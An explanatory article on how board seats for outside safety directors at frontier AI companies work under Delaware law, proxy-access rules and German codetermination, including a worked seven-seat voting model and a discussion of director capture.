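# Limits on board seats for outside safety directors at frontier AI companies

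## How boards are chosen and what a limited number of seats can do

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Like any corporation, it has a board of directors, a small group that chooses the chief executive and answers for the company's largest decisions. Those decisions include whether a new system is safe enough to release, and the executives and investors who weigh that question usually stand to gain from releasing it. This is the reason for having an outside safety director, a board member who is neither an executive nor an investor's representative and whose job is to oversee the risks of the company's AI systems.

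Proposals for outside safety directors often ask for only a few seats. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), proposes letting government regulators appoint one or a few directors at AI companies, but not a majority, so that regulators gain information and some voice without taking control. It also mentions AI safety organisations as possible appointers. Whether a few seats can secure independent oversight depends partly on the people involved and partly on corporate law, mostly that of Delaware, where a majority of large American companies incorporate.

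### What a board decides

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) is the company's founding document, and the bylaws set more detailed rules. Shareholders, who own the company, elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes such as mergers.

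Directors usually act by majority vote, which means four votes on a seven-person board with everyone present. A majority of the directors also makes a quorum, so if only four attend, three can pass a motion. The charter or bylaws may require a larger majority, and the charter may give some directors more than one vote each, so the number of seats is only a rough measure of power.

Boards do much of their work in committees. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), a typical American board delegates audit, executive pay and governance to standing committees. A board committee at a Delaware company can exercise nearly all of the board's powers if a board resolution or the bylaws grant them, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve a merger.

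Under this default law, executives must bring the release of a new AI model to the board only if the charter, the bylaws or a board resolution requires it. Without such a requirement, a safety director may have no chance to vote on a release.

### Nominating, electing, removing, vetoing

When people say a group "appoints" a director, they may mean any of four powers, and the group may hold one without the others.

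At most listed companies, the board nominates candidates for its own seats, and shareholders see no rival list. All voting shareholders ordinarily elect the directors together, but a charter can create a separate class of shares whose holders alone elect one or more directors. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake holds special shares that let it elect part of the board.

The power to remove a director largely follows the power to elect one. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director with or without cause. Where a class of shares elected the director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Fellow directors cannot remove a director, and they cannot easily get around this rule. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's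 specialist business court, struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

A veto over appointments lets its holder keep a candidate off the board but not choose who joins it. This is much weaker than the power to elect directors, because the people who choose the candidates can keep proposing similar ones until the veto holder accepts one.

A safety body that can only nominate directors depends on the voters to elect them. If it elects a director whom someone else can remove, that director may defer to whoever holds the removal power on a difficult vote.

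Consent rights over a company's actions can matter more than board seats. One example comes from a financing dispute at a company named MPower, which reached the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). A governance agreement entitled one investor, Tilden Park, to appoint four directors and another, King Street, to appoint three. If those seven made up the whole board, King Street's directors could lose every vote four to three. But the agreement also required both investors' written consent before the company could issue shares, borrow more, merge, change the size of the board, or hire or fire managers, so King Street could block any of these actions without a fourth seat.

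All of these rights depend on documents that can be changed. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*, an April 2026 opinion from the Delaware Courts, holders of one class of preferred shares had their own director under an agreement among investors. A later version of the agreement abolished the seat and the class's other protections. After that change, by the company's own analysis, a sale at $1.2 billion would have returned these shareholders 4% of their original investment. They argued that the agreement implied a permanent seat. The judge disagreed, because the agreement allowed amendments and did not protect the seat from them. Anyone drafting a safety seat should therefore ask who can amend the clause that creates it and who can enlarge the board. Enlarging a board from seven seats to eleven would reduce the voting share of three safety directors from 43% to 27%.

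### Caps and reserved seats

A seat cap is the maximum number of seats a given nominator may fill. Reserving seats sets a minimum, because only a named group or body may fill them. The two are easy to confuse because "up to two directors" sounds like "two directors", but a nominator with a cap of two may have no directors on the board.

Company bylaws tend to supply caps. A proxy-access bylaw, for instance, lets shareholders list their own nominees on the company's ballot, commonly for no more than a fifth of the seats. The purpose of such a limit is to stop a minority from taking over the board through the nominating process, and the nominees must still win the election. Safety advocates worry about the opposite danger, that nobody with their concerns will get in at all, and so they have reason to prefer the floor. (A rule can do both jobs. If a charter reserves three of seven seats for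 a safety body and gives the other four to ordinary shareholders, three is that body's floor and its ceiling.)

The difference is greatest at a controlled company, which Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018) defines as a listed company in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for directors. Under ordinary voting rules, that holder decides who fills every seat open to a general vote. Outsiders could nominate a full slate of safety experts and lose all seven contests, so raising the cap would not help them. Stock-exchange rules on independence don't solve this problem, because controlled companies are exempt from several of them. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* notes that a controlled company on Nasdaq does not need a majority of independent directors. An outsider can join the board against the controlling holder's wishes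 only through a seat that the holder can neither fill nor abolish.

### Whom a director must serve

Even if a safety organisation wins the right to choose a director, that director will not be its representative. Every Delaware director owes two duties to the company and all its shareholders together, whoever filled the seat. The duty of care requires directors to be reasonably diligent and to get the important information before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own or anyone else's.

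In *Guilbeau*, a Delaware court rejected preferred shareholders' claim that "their" director had to protect their class and vote against deals that harmed it. The court reasoned that such a "constituency director" would serve two masters whose interests could readily diverge.

Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) compares *Guilbeau* with two other rulings from the same spring. On its reading, directors may consult the people who chose them, and may side with them, provided that they act in good faith for the company as a whole, but they may not take orders from them. In *Zync v. Porsche Investments Management*, an investor had placed one of its own employees on a three-member board. The company alleged that he stalled urgently needed financing because he would not act without the investor's approval, and that he passed the investor confidential information. The judge let claims proceed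 against both the director and the investor. No court has yet tested the allegations at trial, but a safety organisation that put a member of its own staff on an AI company's board would invite the same conflict. It would do better to choose someone who does not work for it.

Mayer Brown also observes that a shareholder is usually better off holding a veto directly than giving it to a director. Directors must use all their powers in the company's interest. A shareholder with a contractual consent right has more freedom, though it still can't use that right maliciously. If the aim is to be able to stop a dangerous release over the objections of everyone with money at stake, this is an argument for placing that power outside the board.

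Directors' duties also depend on the type of company. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to increase its long-term value for shareholders. They can spend money on safety, and often have good commercial reasons to, but legally they can treat the benefit to everyone else only as a means to that end. A for-profit company can instead choose to be a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

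*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by the lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, reports that no Delaware court had ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors until *Drakes Landing* in July 2026. In that case, shareholders of MPower, a PBC, complained that its board had given away control too cheaply, and the judge dismissed the case. PBC directors selling control need not simply get the best price, and a statutory safe harbour protects a balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

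This gives a safety director useful but limited support. It provides legal cover for a vote that costs shareholders money, but also for colleagues who strike the balance the other way. The statute creates no duty to members of the public who would suffer from a bad decision, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the balancing. Two years before *Drakes Landing*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued that a company could treat its public benefit as a pretext, and nothing in the ruling makes that harder. The PBC form gives a board more discretion, but how the board uses it still depends on who its members are.

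### From one seat to a majority

One director out of seven can have some influence even if outvoted every time. According to Bloomberg Law's *So You've Got a Shareholder-Nominated Director, Now What*, all directors are entitled to proper notice of meetings, a chance to attend and speak, and the information they need to do their job. A safety director can therefore ask to see test results before a launch, question the executive who signed them off, and have the minutes record a dissent. A lone director can also force a discussion by refusing to sign a written consent, because Delaware boards can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing. The majority can still outvote that director at the meeting. As a last resort, a director can resign at any time, which can alert outsiders that something is wrong but means losing the seat and the rights that came with it. Going public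 while still on the board is riskier, since sharing confidential information in a way that harms the company can breach the duty of loyalty.

A majority may be tempted to work around a minority's director. Laster and Zeberkiewicz, in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2015), caution boards to think carefully before excluding such a director from fundamental matters. Their warning deserves some weight because Travis Laster is also the judge who decided *Guilbeau* and *Zync*.

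A board observer attends meetings and receives papers, but has fewer rights than a director and no vote. In 2019 a federal appeals court held, by two votes to one, that observers at a company selling shares did not perform functions similar to a director's. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2019) identified three reasons: the observers could not vote, shareholders could not vote them out, and they owed shareholders no duty of loyalty. Observers' access to information also depends on their contracts. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Board Observer* reports that these contracts frequently let companies withhold legally privileged papers, trade secrets and other sensitive material. At an AI company, that could easily include the test results of an unreleased model, which a safety observer would want to read.

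Safety directors who are a minority on the board can still be a majority on one of its committees. Two of them on a three-person safety committee control its decisions, and they can hold back a release if the board has given the committee that power. If the board granted the power by resolution, it can ordinarily revoke it the same way, with the votes of four unsympathetic directors out of seven. A committee is much harder to dismantle if its powers and membership are set in the charter.

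A charter can also create a blocking minority. If a decision requires five of seven votes, any three directors can prevent it. This is the easiest way to make a small number of seats count, but three safety directors could only refuse a release, not order a new round of testing. Which decisions the rule covers also matters a great deal. If it applies to every important decision about a model, rather than only to releases, three commercially minded directors could block a pause.

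A board majority can set safety policy, decide who sits on the committees and replace the chief executive, while a minority can only ask for these things. In *DSM Holdco v. Demoulas*, the third case in the Mayer Brown guide, three outside directors on a five-member board dismissed a chief executive who had fallen out with his sisters, the shareholders who had put those directors on the board. The judge rejected his claim that the directors were beholden to his sisters. Some of the directors had talked to the sisters, but the three had joined the board over several years, shared no single agenda and tried hard to work with him first. Whoever holds the votes to remove directors can still end a majority's control. The right to choose a majority can also make its holder a "controlling stockholder" under Delaware law, which exposes any deal between that holder and the company to closer scrutiny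 in court.

### A seven-seat example

A simple model can illustrate how much each extra seat adds when the safety directors want the board to act. Its numbers are invented and are not based on any real board.

Seven directors vote on a costly safety measure, and four votes pass it. A bloc of *k* safety directors always votes in favour. Each of the other 7 − *k* directors independently backs the measure with probability 0.1. The bloc decides the outcome when the measure passes with its votes and would fail without them. For that, the number of backers among the other directors, *j*, must be at least 4 − *k* (or the measure fails anyway) and at most 3 (or it passes anyway). The probability is a binomial sum:

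P(*k*) = Σ C(7 − *k*, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(7 − *k* − *j*), for *j* from 4 − *k* to 3

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. With a bloc of two there are five other directors, and either two or three of them must agree. The first case has probability 10 × 0.01 × 0.729 = 0.0729 and the second 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081, which add up to 8.1%. The last column of the table repeats the exercise with friendlier colleagues.

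| Size of united bloc | Other directors | Backers needed among them | Bloc decides (each backs with probability 0.1) | Bloc decides (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | exactly 3 | 1.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 8.1% | 44% |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 34% | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | any number | 100% | 100% |

The case for accepting a minority of seats depends heavily on who holds the rest. The fourth seat is worth more than the first three together if the other directors are hostile, but much of the gain comes from earlier seats if they are friendlier.

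The assumption that directors vote independently is the most likely to fail, because they read the same papers, hear the same chief executive and face the same competitors. In the extreme case, the other directors always vote together, all in favour a tenth of the time and all against otherwise. One, two or three safety directors then never decide a vote, because the others number at least four when they are in favour, enough to pass the measure themselves, and the safety directors are too few to pass it when the others are against. Milder pressure has mixed effects. Suppose that commercial urgency stops any colleague from backing the measure in half of all votes, and that each colleague backs it with probability 0.2 in the other half. The average probability of support is still 0.1, but a single safety director decides more votes than under independence, about 4%, while a bloc of three decides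 fewer, 29%.

The assumption also fails when a safety director persuades colleagues, which is a more hopeful case. If one safety director raises each of the six colleagues' probability of voting for the measure from 0.1 to 0.3, its chance of passing rises from 1.6% to about 26%. Adding a second safety director who persuades nobody would raise that chance only to 8.1%. On these numbers, an expert whom the other directors trust is worth more than an extra silent vote, which ought to influence whom an appointing body picks.

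### Capture

The model also assumes that the bloc will keep voting together. That assumption can fail through capture, the process by which overseers come to serve those they oversee. On a board, capture can work through selection, pay, social ties and information, without bribery and often without bad faith.

If the company's leaders choose the safety directors, they can choose agreeable ones, and the label "independent" is a weak check on this. LawCast's *Nasdaq Board Independence Standards* explains that certain relationships disqualify a director from counting as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but the board itself judges the remaining cases. It helps to have separate overseers choose the directors instead of shareholders or executives. But if those overseers also pick their own successors, a group that has drifted from its purpose can keep choosing people who share its views.

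Pay influences directors more gradually. Delaware boards normally set their own members' fees, so a director who wants to keep the fee has a reason to stay on good terms with the rest of the board. Company shares are a stronger incentive, because a director who holds them may lose money whenever a launch is delayed. Under Nasdaq rules, owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director from being considered independent.

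Social ties are harder to regulate. Directors spend years with the same executives, often know the same people, and find it personally hard to be the one who always objects. Delaware's test of loyalty covers directors under another person's influence only if that influence is strong enough to undermine their ability to judge a matter on its merits. Ordinary friendliness falls well below that threshold, but it can still lead directors to question executives less sharply.

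Information may be the most serious channel at an AI company, because few outsiders can check what they hear. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This is a sensible liability rule, but it means a safety director without separate advisers can meet every legal duty while relying entirely on the people who built the systems for information about them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise a similar worry about government regulators, who may know far less about AI than the firms they supervise.

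In the seven-seat example, a four-person safety bloc decides every vote. If one member is captured and begins to vote like the other directors, the remaining three decide only about a third of votes. People outside the boardroom might not notice, because the number of safety seats stays the same.

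## Proxy access: shareholder nominees capped at a fifth of the board

A shareholder who wants a safety expert on the board of a listed American company can nominate one, but has to pay for the campaign. The company sends every shareholder a proxy statement describing the board's candidates and a proxy card for voting without attending the meeting. Traditionally, a challenger had to prepare and send out its own versions of both. Few shareholders find this worthwhile because, as Becker, Bergstresser and Subramanian (2010) point out in *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?*, the company repays the expenses only if the challenger wins control of the board, while any rise in the share price benefits all shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

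Proxy access makes it cheaper for shareholders to nominate directors by requiring the company to list their nominees in its own proxy materials. It also restricts who may nominate and how many seats they may contest, and this limit on seats is the best-known one at American companies.

### The federal rule of 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first considered proxy access in 1942. It proposed a version in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and withdrew it under pressure from business groups. The financial crisis revived the idea, and in July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC explicit authority to adopt such a rule. A month later the SEC adopted one by three votes to two. According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), the Republican commissioners dissented.

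The new Rule 14a-11 let shareholders, alone or in groups, nominate one director or up to 25% of the board, whichever was greater, and add a statement of up to 500 words for each nominee. They had to have held at least 3% of the company's voting power continuously for three years, and they could not be holding their shares to change control of the company. If several groups qualified, the largest holder's nominees went on the ballot, so two groups could not each claim a quarter of the board. *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations* (2010), the SEC release that accompanied the rule, presented it as a way for shareholders to exercise rights they already had under state law.

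The rule never took effect. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged it in September 2010, and the SEC suspended it while the case was pending. In July 2011 a federal appeals court struck it down. Judge Ginsburg wrote in *Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (2011) that the SEC had failed in its statutory duty to assess the rule's economic effects.

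The court found several faults in the SEC's reasoning. The agency had suggested that boards might choose not to fight shareholder nominees, which the court called "mere speculation". It did not estimate the cost of a fight, although the Chamber had supplied figures from recent contests of $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. It dismissed studies that found worse performance after dissidents won seats, and relied instead on two studies that the court considered "relatively unpersuasive". It attributed the costs of contested elections to state law but credited the benefits to its own rule. It also assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when estimating its benefits, but rarely when estimating its costs.

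The court also criticised the SEC for neglecting the risk posed by shareholders with special interests. Business groups had warned that union and public pension funds would use the threat of nominating directors to extract concessions unrelated to the share price, such as better benefits for unionised workers. Opponents could make the same complaint about a group that nominated safety directors, especially if the group would accept a lower share price in return for slower releases. A nominee must still persuade other shareholders to win a seat, but the court did not think this resolved the problem, because a company bears costs when it campaigns against a losing nominee or gives in to avoid a campaign.

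Proxy access remained lawful. The SEC lost because of its economic analysis and could have tried again with a better one, but *The Latest on Proxy Access* (2019) still listed the 2010 rule as the agency's most recent attempt.

### How company bylaws replaced it

The SEC had made a second change in 2010, which nobody challenged in court. From September 2011, it let shareholders propose proxy-access bylaws at individual companies. Delaware had confirmed in 2009 that bylaws could provide for proxy access, so shareholders who wanted it now had to persuade companies one at a time.

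Bhandari, Iliev and Kalodimos (2016), in *Governance Changes through Shareholder Initiatives*, counted 338 proxy access proposals at 262 companies between 2012 and 2016. Shareholders voted on 12 proposals in 2012, and a majority supported two. In 2015 they voted on 91, and a majority supported 53. Most of these votes were advisory, but boards that ignore a majority of their shareholders risk losing support at the next election.

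Two developments explain much of the jump. New York City's comptroller, Scott Stringer, filed proposals at 75 companies at once as part of his Boardroom Accountability Project. IR Impact's *Proxy access* (2015) reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, then switched from judging each proposal separately to generally supporting those with the terms of the old federal rule: ownership of 3% of the shares for three years, and nominees for up to a quarter of the board.

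Companies kept the ownership and holding-period requirements but usually lowered the cap on shareholder nominees to 20% of the board. Hedge Fund Alpha describes the typical bylaw as requiring 3% of the shares for three years, with up to 20 shareholders allowed to pool their holdings. Some bylaws also guarantee at least two nominees, which matters on small boards because the cap is rounded down to a whole seat.

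| Board size | Rule 14a-11: one seat or 25%, whichever is greater | Bylaw with a 20% cap | Bylaw with a 20% cap and a minimum of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 directors | 1 (25% is 1.75) | 1 (20% is 1.4) | 2 |
| 12 directors | 3 (25% is exactly 3) | 2 (20% is 2.4) | 2 |

A fifth of a seven-person board rounds down to one seat, so the minimum of two doubles the number of nominees and lets them hold 29% of the seats. In the earlier seven-seat example with hostile colleagues, adding a second safety director raised the chance that safety directors would decide a vote from 1.5% to 8.1%. On a twelve-person board, lowering the cap from a quarter to a fifth reduces the number of nominees from three to two. A motion there needs seven votes if everyone attends, so the nominees would need five allies instead of four.

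Bhandari and colleagues were puzzled that these terms were nearly uniform, since the best threshold should depend on who owns a company's shares. They suggested that shareholders found it too much trouble to work out and agree on different terms for each firm. A percentage threshold is also far harder to meet at a large company. A 3% stake costs $30 million at a company worth $1 billion and $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion.

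### What investors thought proxy access was worth

Several studies have tried to estimate the value of proxy access from share prices, using a method called an event study. The researcher finds a day when unexpected news arrived, estimates how each share would have moved without it, and subtracts that from the actual move. The difference, called the "abnormal return", is treated as a measure of how investors valued the news.

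Becker and colleagues studied share prices on October 4, 2010, when the SEC surprised most observers by suspending its rule. If investors valued proxy access, the share prices of the companies most exposed to the rule should have fallen that day relative to the rest. The researchers measured exposure by how much of each company belonged to institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds, particularly those with a record of activism, since these were the most likely to nominate directors.

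Companies with high institutional ownership did 42 basis points (0.42 percentage points) worse that day than companies with low institutional ownership. An extra 10 percentage points of ownership by activist institutions was associated with a fall of 51 to 59 basis points, or roughly $550 million at a company worth $100 billion. The figure for institutions of all kinds was only 9 to 16 basis points, and statistically weaker. The effect of institutional ownership also appeared smaller at Delaware companies, which fits the theory, since Delaware law already let their shareholders seek proxy access without the SEC.

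This evidence comes from a single day, so any other news that hit institutionally owned companies on October 4 could distort it. Bhandari and colleagues checked it against a different event. In November 2014 the New York City comptroller announced his 75 targets without warning, and the average target's shares gained 53 basis points more than expected, a total of $10.3 billion. The researchers then ranked the targets by how their shares had moved on October 4, 2010. In *Progress in Understanding Proxy Access and the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2017), an account of an earlier draft, they reported that the fifth of companies with the most to gain on that measure rose by 137 basis points, while the fifth with the least to gain fell by 7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors therefore singled out the same companies in two unrelated events four years apart, which would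 be unlikely if they were reacting to something other than proxy access.

By contrast, the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, examined 65 proxy-access ballots completed by June 2015 and estimated that shareholders lost $14.6 billion at the companies where the proposals passed. This estimate deserves less weight because investors can often predict a ballot's result and adjust the share price beforehand, whereas the comptroller's announcement surprised them. But some studies of the federal rule also found that proxy access could reduce the value of certain companies. Overall, the evidence suggests that investors expected proxy access to help many firms, and to have little effect on others or do them some harm.

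The companies that adopted proxy access were often not the ones that stood to gain from it. The final version of *Governance Changes through Shareholder Initiatives* (2020) found that shareholders did not target their proposals at companies that would benefit, and were no more likely to vote for proposals there. It also found that managers resisted hardest where proxy access would have been most valuable. Adoptions ended up concentrated at large firms that were already well governed. An AI company whose board most needed an outsider might likewise resist proxy access the most.

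These studies measure what investors expected to earn, not safety directly. A director who delays a profitable product could benefit the public while lowering the share price. At best, the studies are evidence against the narrower objection that letting shareholders nominate a few directors is inherently destructive to a business.

### Why shareholders almost never use it

When the SEC adopted its rule, it expected shareholders to nominate directors at about 51 companies a year, down from its first estimate of 269. *Proxy Access* (2020), a five-year review, found that shareholders had used the bylaws that replaced the rule once in the United States by the end of 2019. The numbers are not directly comparable because the federal rule would have covered many more companies, but more than 250 firms had adopted proxy access by 2016, and 76 did so in 2019.

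The first attempt at a proxy access nomination shows how a board can use a bylaw's conditions to keep a nominee off the ballot. In November 2016 GAMCO, Mario Gabelli's investment firm, tried to nominate one director at National Fuel Gas, an American energy company. Davis Polk's *First Proxy Access Nomination Surprises* notes that GAMCO owned 7.81% of the shares, well over twice the usual threshold, and that the company had adopted its bylaw only that March.

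The bylaw required a nominating shareholder to declare that it had not bought its shares to change or influence control of the company. Jones Day's *Proxy Access Denied* (2016) describes GAMCO's nominee as the first proxy-access nominee to be rejected. According to Stinson's *First Proxy Access Nominee Rejected*, the board cited GAMCO's "past conduct and current actions" as evidence that it wanted to influence control.

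Such a condition is awkward for anyone with strong views about how a company should behave. A shareholder who had publicly urged an AI company to stop training a model or replace its chief executive might face the same accusation, even if it sought just one seat. The shareholder could contest the board's decision in court, but the election might be over before it won.

Most activist investors had little reason to use proxy access. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proxy Access in Action* (2016) reports the conventional wisdom at the time that the holding period was too long and a fifth of the board was too small a reward. Activists often want changes within a year of buying their shares, long before they could qualify. If they want only one more director, they can try to negotiate a settlement with the company. Proxy access can also be less flexible than a separate campaign. At National Fuel Gas, if GAMCO's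 nominee had dropped out before the end of the contest, he would have been ineligible for the next two nomination windows.

Proxy access bylaws are rarely used, but Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the power to nominate can discipline an unresponsive board even when nobody exercises it. That is plausible at a company where a nominee might win, but a board has little to fear from a nominee who is certain to lose.

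### The universal proxy card

The SEC's universal proxy card rule has given challengers a better option since 2022. It took effect on September 1 of that year, according to Georgeson's *2025 Proxy Season Report* (2025). Before then, a shareholder voting by proxy in a contested election usually had to choose between the company's card and the challenger's, and could not easily vote for candidates from both. Each side's card must now list all the candidates, so a shareholder can vote for, say, six of the board's nominees and one of the challenger's.

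The rule has no 3% threshold, three-year wait or cap, and a challenger can contest every seat. But the challenger must file its own proxy statement, contact the holders of at least 67% of the voting power and meet the company's nomination deadlines. A campaign at a large company can still cost millions of dollars.

The universal proxy card helps a single outsider most, because shareholders can replace one weak director without endorsing a whole rival slate. Mondaq's *Proxy Season Hot Topics* (2024) summarises a panel of practitioners who thought the card had lowered the barriers to contests and seemed to encourage settlements. A safety advocate might therefore get a director onto a board through a settlement, without a vote, if the board thinks it could lose the contest.

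A challenger may need very little stock to win board seats. In 2021, before the rule took effect, the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three of ExxonMobil's twelve seats with about 0.02% of the company's shares, far too few to qualify for proxy access. It campaigned on ExxonMobil's financial returns and climate change strategy, and won because large institutions agreed with its case, which it had made largely in terms of money. A campaign for safety directors would probably have to make a financial case too, for instance that a serious accident would expose the company to lawsuits or regulation.

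### AI companies with a controlling holder

At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, a 3% stake is worth about $45 billion. Twenty shareholders pooling their shares would need an average of $2.25 billion each, and under the usual bylaw each must have owned its shares for three years. Few shareholders in a newly listed company have owned shares that long, apart from early backers and staff.

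Anthropic's co-founders, who hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes through a special class of shares, could outvote even shareholders who met those terms. In an ordinary election, shareholders can cast all their votes for each open seat, so the co-founders, if they vote together, can defeat any rival for the seats that shareholders fill. A universal proxy card doesn't change this, because it only affects how candidates reach voters.

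Cumulative voting would change the result, because it lets a shareholder put all its votes on a few candidates. To guarantee electing *s* directors to a board of *n*, a united group needs more than *s*/(*n* + 1) of the votes. For three seats out of seven that is 3/8, or 37.5%, so a united minority with 49.9% could guarantee itself three seats. A fourth would take more than 50%. Delaware allows cumulative voting only if the company's charter provides for it, and a controlling holder has no obvious reason to agree to add it.

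Founders have similar power at other AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes at Meta, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have the same kind of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, which give them a narrow majority if they vote together. Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. A safety nominee cannot win an ordinary election at Meta or SpaceX if the founder is opposed. At Alphabet, other shareholders' votes could decide the election if either Page or Brin supported the nominee.

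Shareholders of these companies can still submit proposals asking for, say, a report on the risks of AI. Such proposals are usually advisory, and a controlling holder can vote them down as easily as it can vote down a nominee. They let other investors register an opinion, and a large vote by those investors can embarrass a board. But companies can now keep proposals off the ballot more easily. *2026 Annual Report and Proxy Season* describes a bulletin that the SEC's staff issued on February 12, 2025 about which proposals companies may exclude. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) found that companies omitted 24% of the proposals filed in the first half of that year, up from 14% in 2024, and attributed the rise partly to new SEC guidance. Filings also fell, from 1,034 to 841.

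In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that, for the proxy season running to September 30, 2026, it would stop giving its view on most of the grounds companies cite for excluding a shareholder proposal. A company that believed it had a reasonable basis for exclusion could omit the proposal, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to persuade the company or sue.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also allows some companies to restrict shareholder proposals. Under federal rules, a shareholder can submit a proposal after holding as little as $2,000 of stock for three years. Senate Bill 1057, which Texas passed in 2025, lets certain listed companies with ties to the state opt into much stricter requirements. The shareholder must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The statute exempts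 director nominations. But at a company where one person has most of the votes, a proposal is often the only practical way for other shareholders to raise a safety concern at the annual meeting, and many small investors and charities cannot meet the stricter requirements.

### Microsoft

Microsoft, which develops its own AI models and holds a large stake in OpenAI, has no controlling shareholder. Each share carries one vote, and the largest shareholders are asset managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. A shareholder nominee could therefore win a board seat without a founder's consent.

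Microsoft adopted a proxy-access bylaw in 2015 with the usual terms: a group of up to 20 shareholders that has held 3% of the stock for three years can nominate up to 20% of the board. Microsoft's size makes the 3% threshold hard to meet. If the company is worth $3 trillion, 3% is $90 billion, twice the figure for Anthropic. The biggest asset managers own that much, but they very rarely nominate directors, and a manager that sought to influence control of a company would face heavier disclosure duties. The universal proxy card is more realistic for a safety group, because even a small shareholder can use it if it can afford the campaign.

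Winning the votes is harder. In December 2024 about 36% of the votes at Microsoft's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the risks in how the company obtains data for training AI, a substantial share for a proposal that the board opposed. But a request for a report commits the company to very little, and some investors who want more disclosure would be reluctant to replace a director. Bhandari and colleagues found that large institutional shareholders were less likely than others to support even proxy-access proposals, perhaps because they already had influence over management and saw less need for a formal right. Shareholders who nominated a safety director at Microsoft would have to persuade many of those institutions that their candidate was better for the company than the incumbent the board wanted to keep.

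## Employee and minority-shareholder seats in Germany and Italy

Proxy access only lets shareholders compete for a few board seats, whereas German law reserves seats for employees and Italian law reserves at least one for minority shareholders. Both systems have existed long enough for researchers to study how directors in a fixed minority behave.

### Germany's employee directors

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and often must approve large investments. At many companies, employees elect part of the supervisory board, a system called codetermination.

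According to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), employees in Germany elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half at larger ones. Even with half the seats, employees have less than half the power, because the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, has a casting vote when the board ties.

Employee directors therefore can't win a contested vote without support from shareholder directors, though they need much less of it when they hold half the seats. On a supervisory board of twelve, a majority is seven votes, so four employee directors need three shareholder directors to vote with them, while six need only one.

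The effect of these directors is hard to measure because companies that have them tend to be larger and differ in other ways from companies that don't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) avoids this problem by using a political compromise in Germany. Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats, regardless of how many people they employed. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed to abolish it only for those incorporated on or after August 10, 1994. Two similar companies incorporated a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards because of the law rather than their owners' preferences.

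The researchers compared 229 stock corporations, some incorporated in the two years before the cutoff and the rest in the two years after it. Because older companies might differ from younger ones anyway, the researchers made the same comparison among 12,639 limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They found no sign that founders had rushed or delayed incorporation to choose which rules would apply. They also confirmed that the reform had changed boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats at those dating from 1994 or earlier and about 3% at younger ones.

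The employee seats had no detectable effect on wages. Estimates of the pay gain for comparable workers ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, none statistically distinguishable from zero, and the main comparisons ruled out a gain of more than about 4%. The seats also did not noticeably increase employees' share of their company's success. With or without employee directors, a company whose workers were 10% more productive paid them less than 1% more.

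Jäger and colleagues found more capital per worker, such as buildings, equipment and patents, at companies with employee directors. The estimated difference was more than 50%, but so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero. A big fall in investment is unlikely, which contradicts a well-known 1979 argument by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that employees with control rights would consume a company's assets and frighten off investors. The researchers found no effect on profits, although they had no data on dividends.

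The evidence on outsourcing is weaker. Jäger and colleagues reported in the paper's first version that employee directors reduced outsourcing. Their August 2020 revision used a smaller sample with better wage data, and the estimated effect fell to about zero.

### Why a third of the seats changed so little

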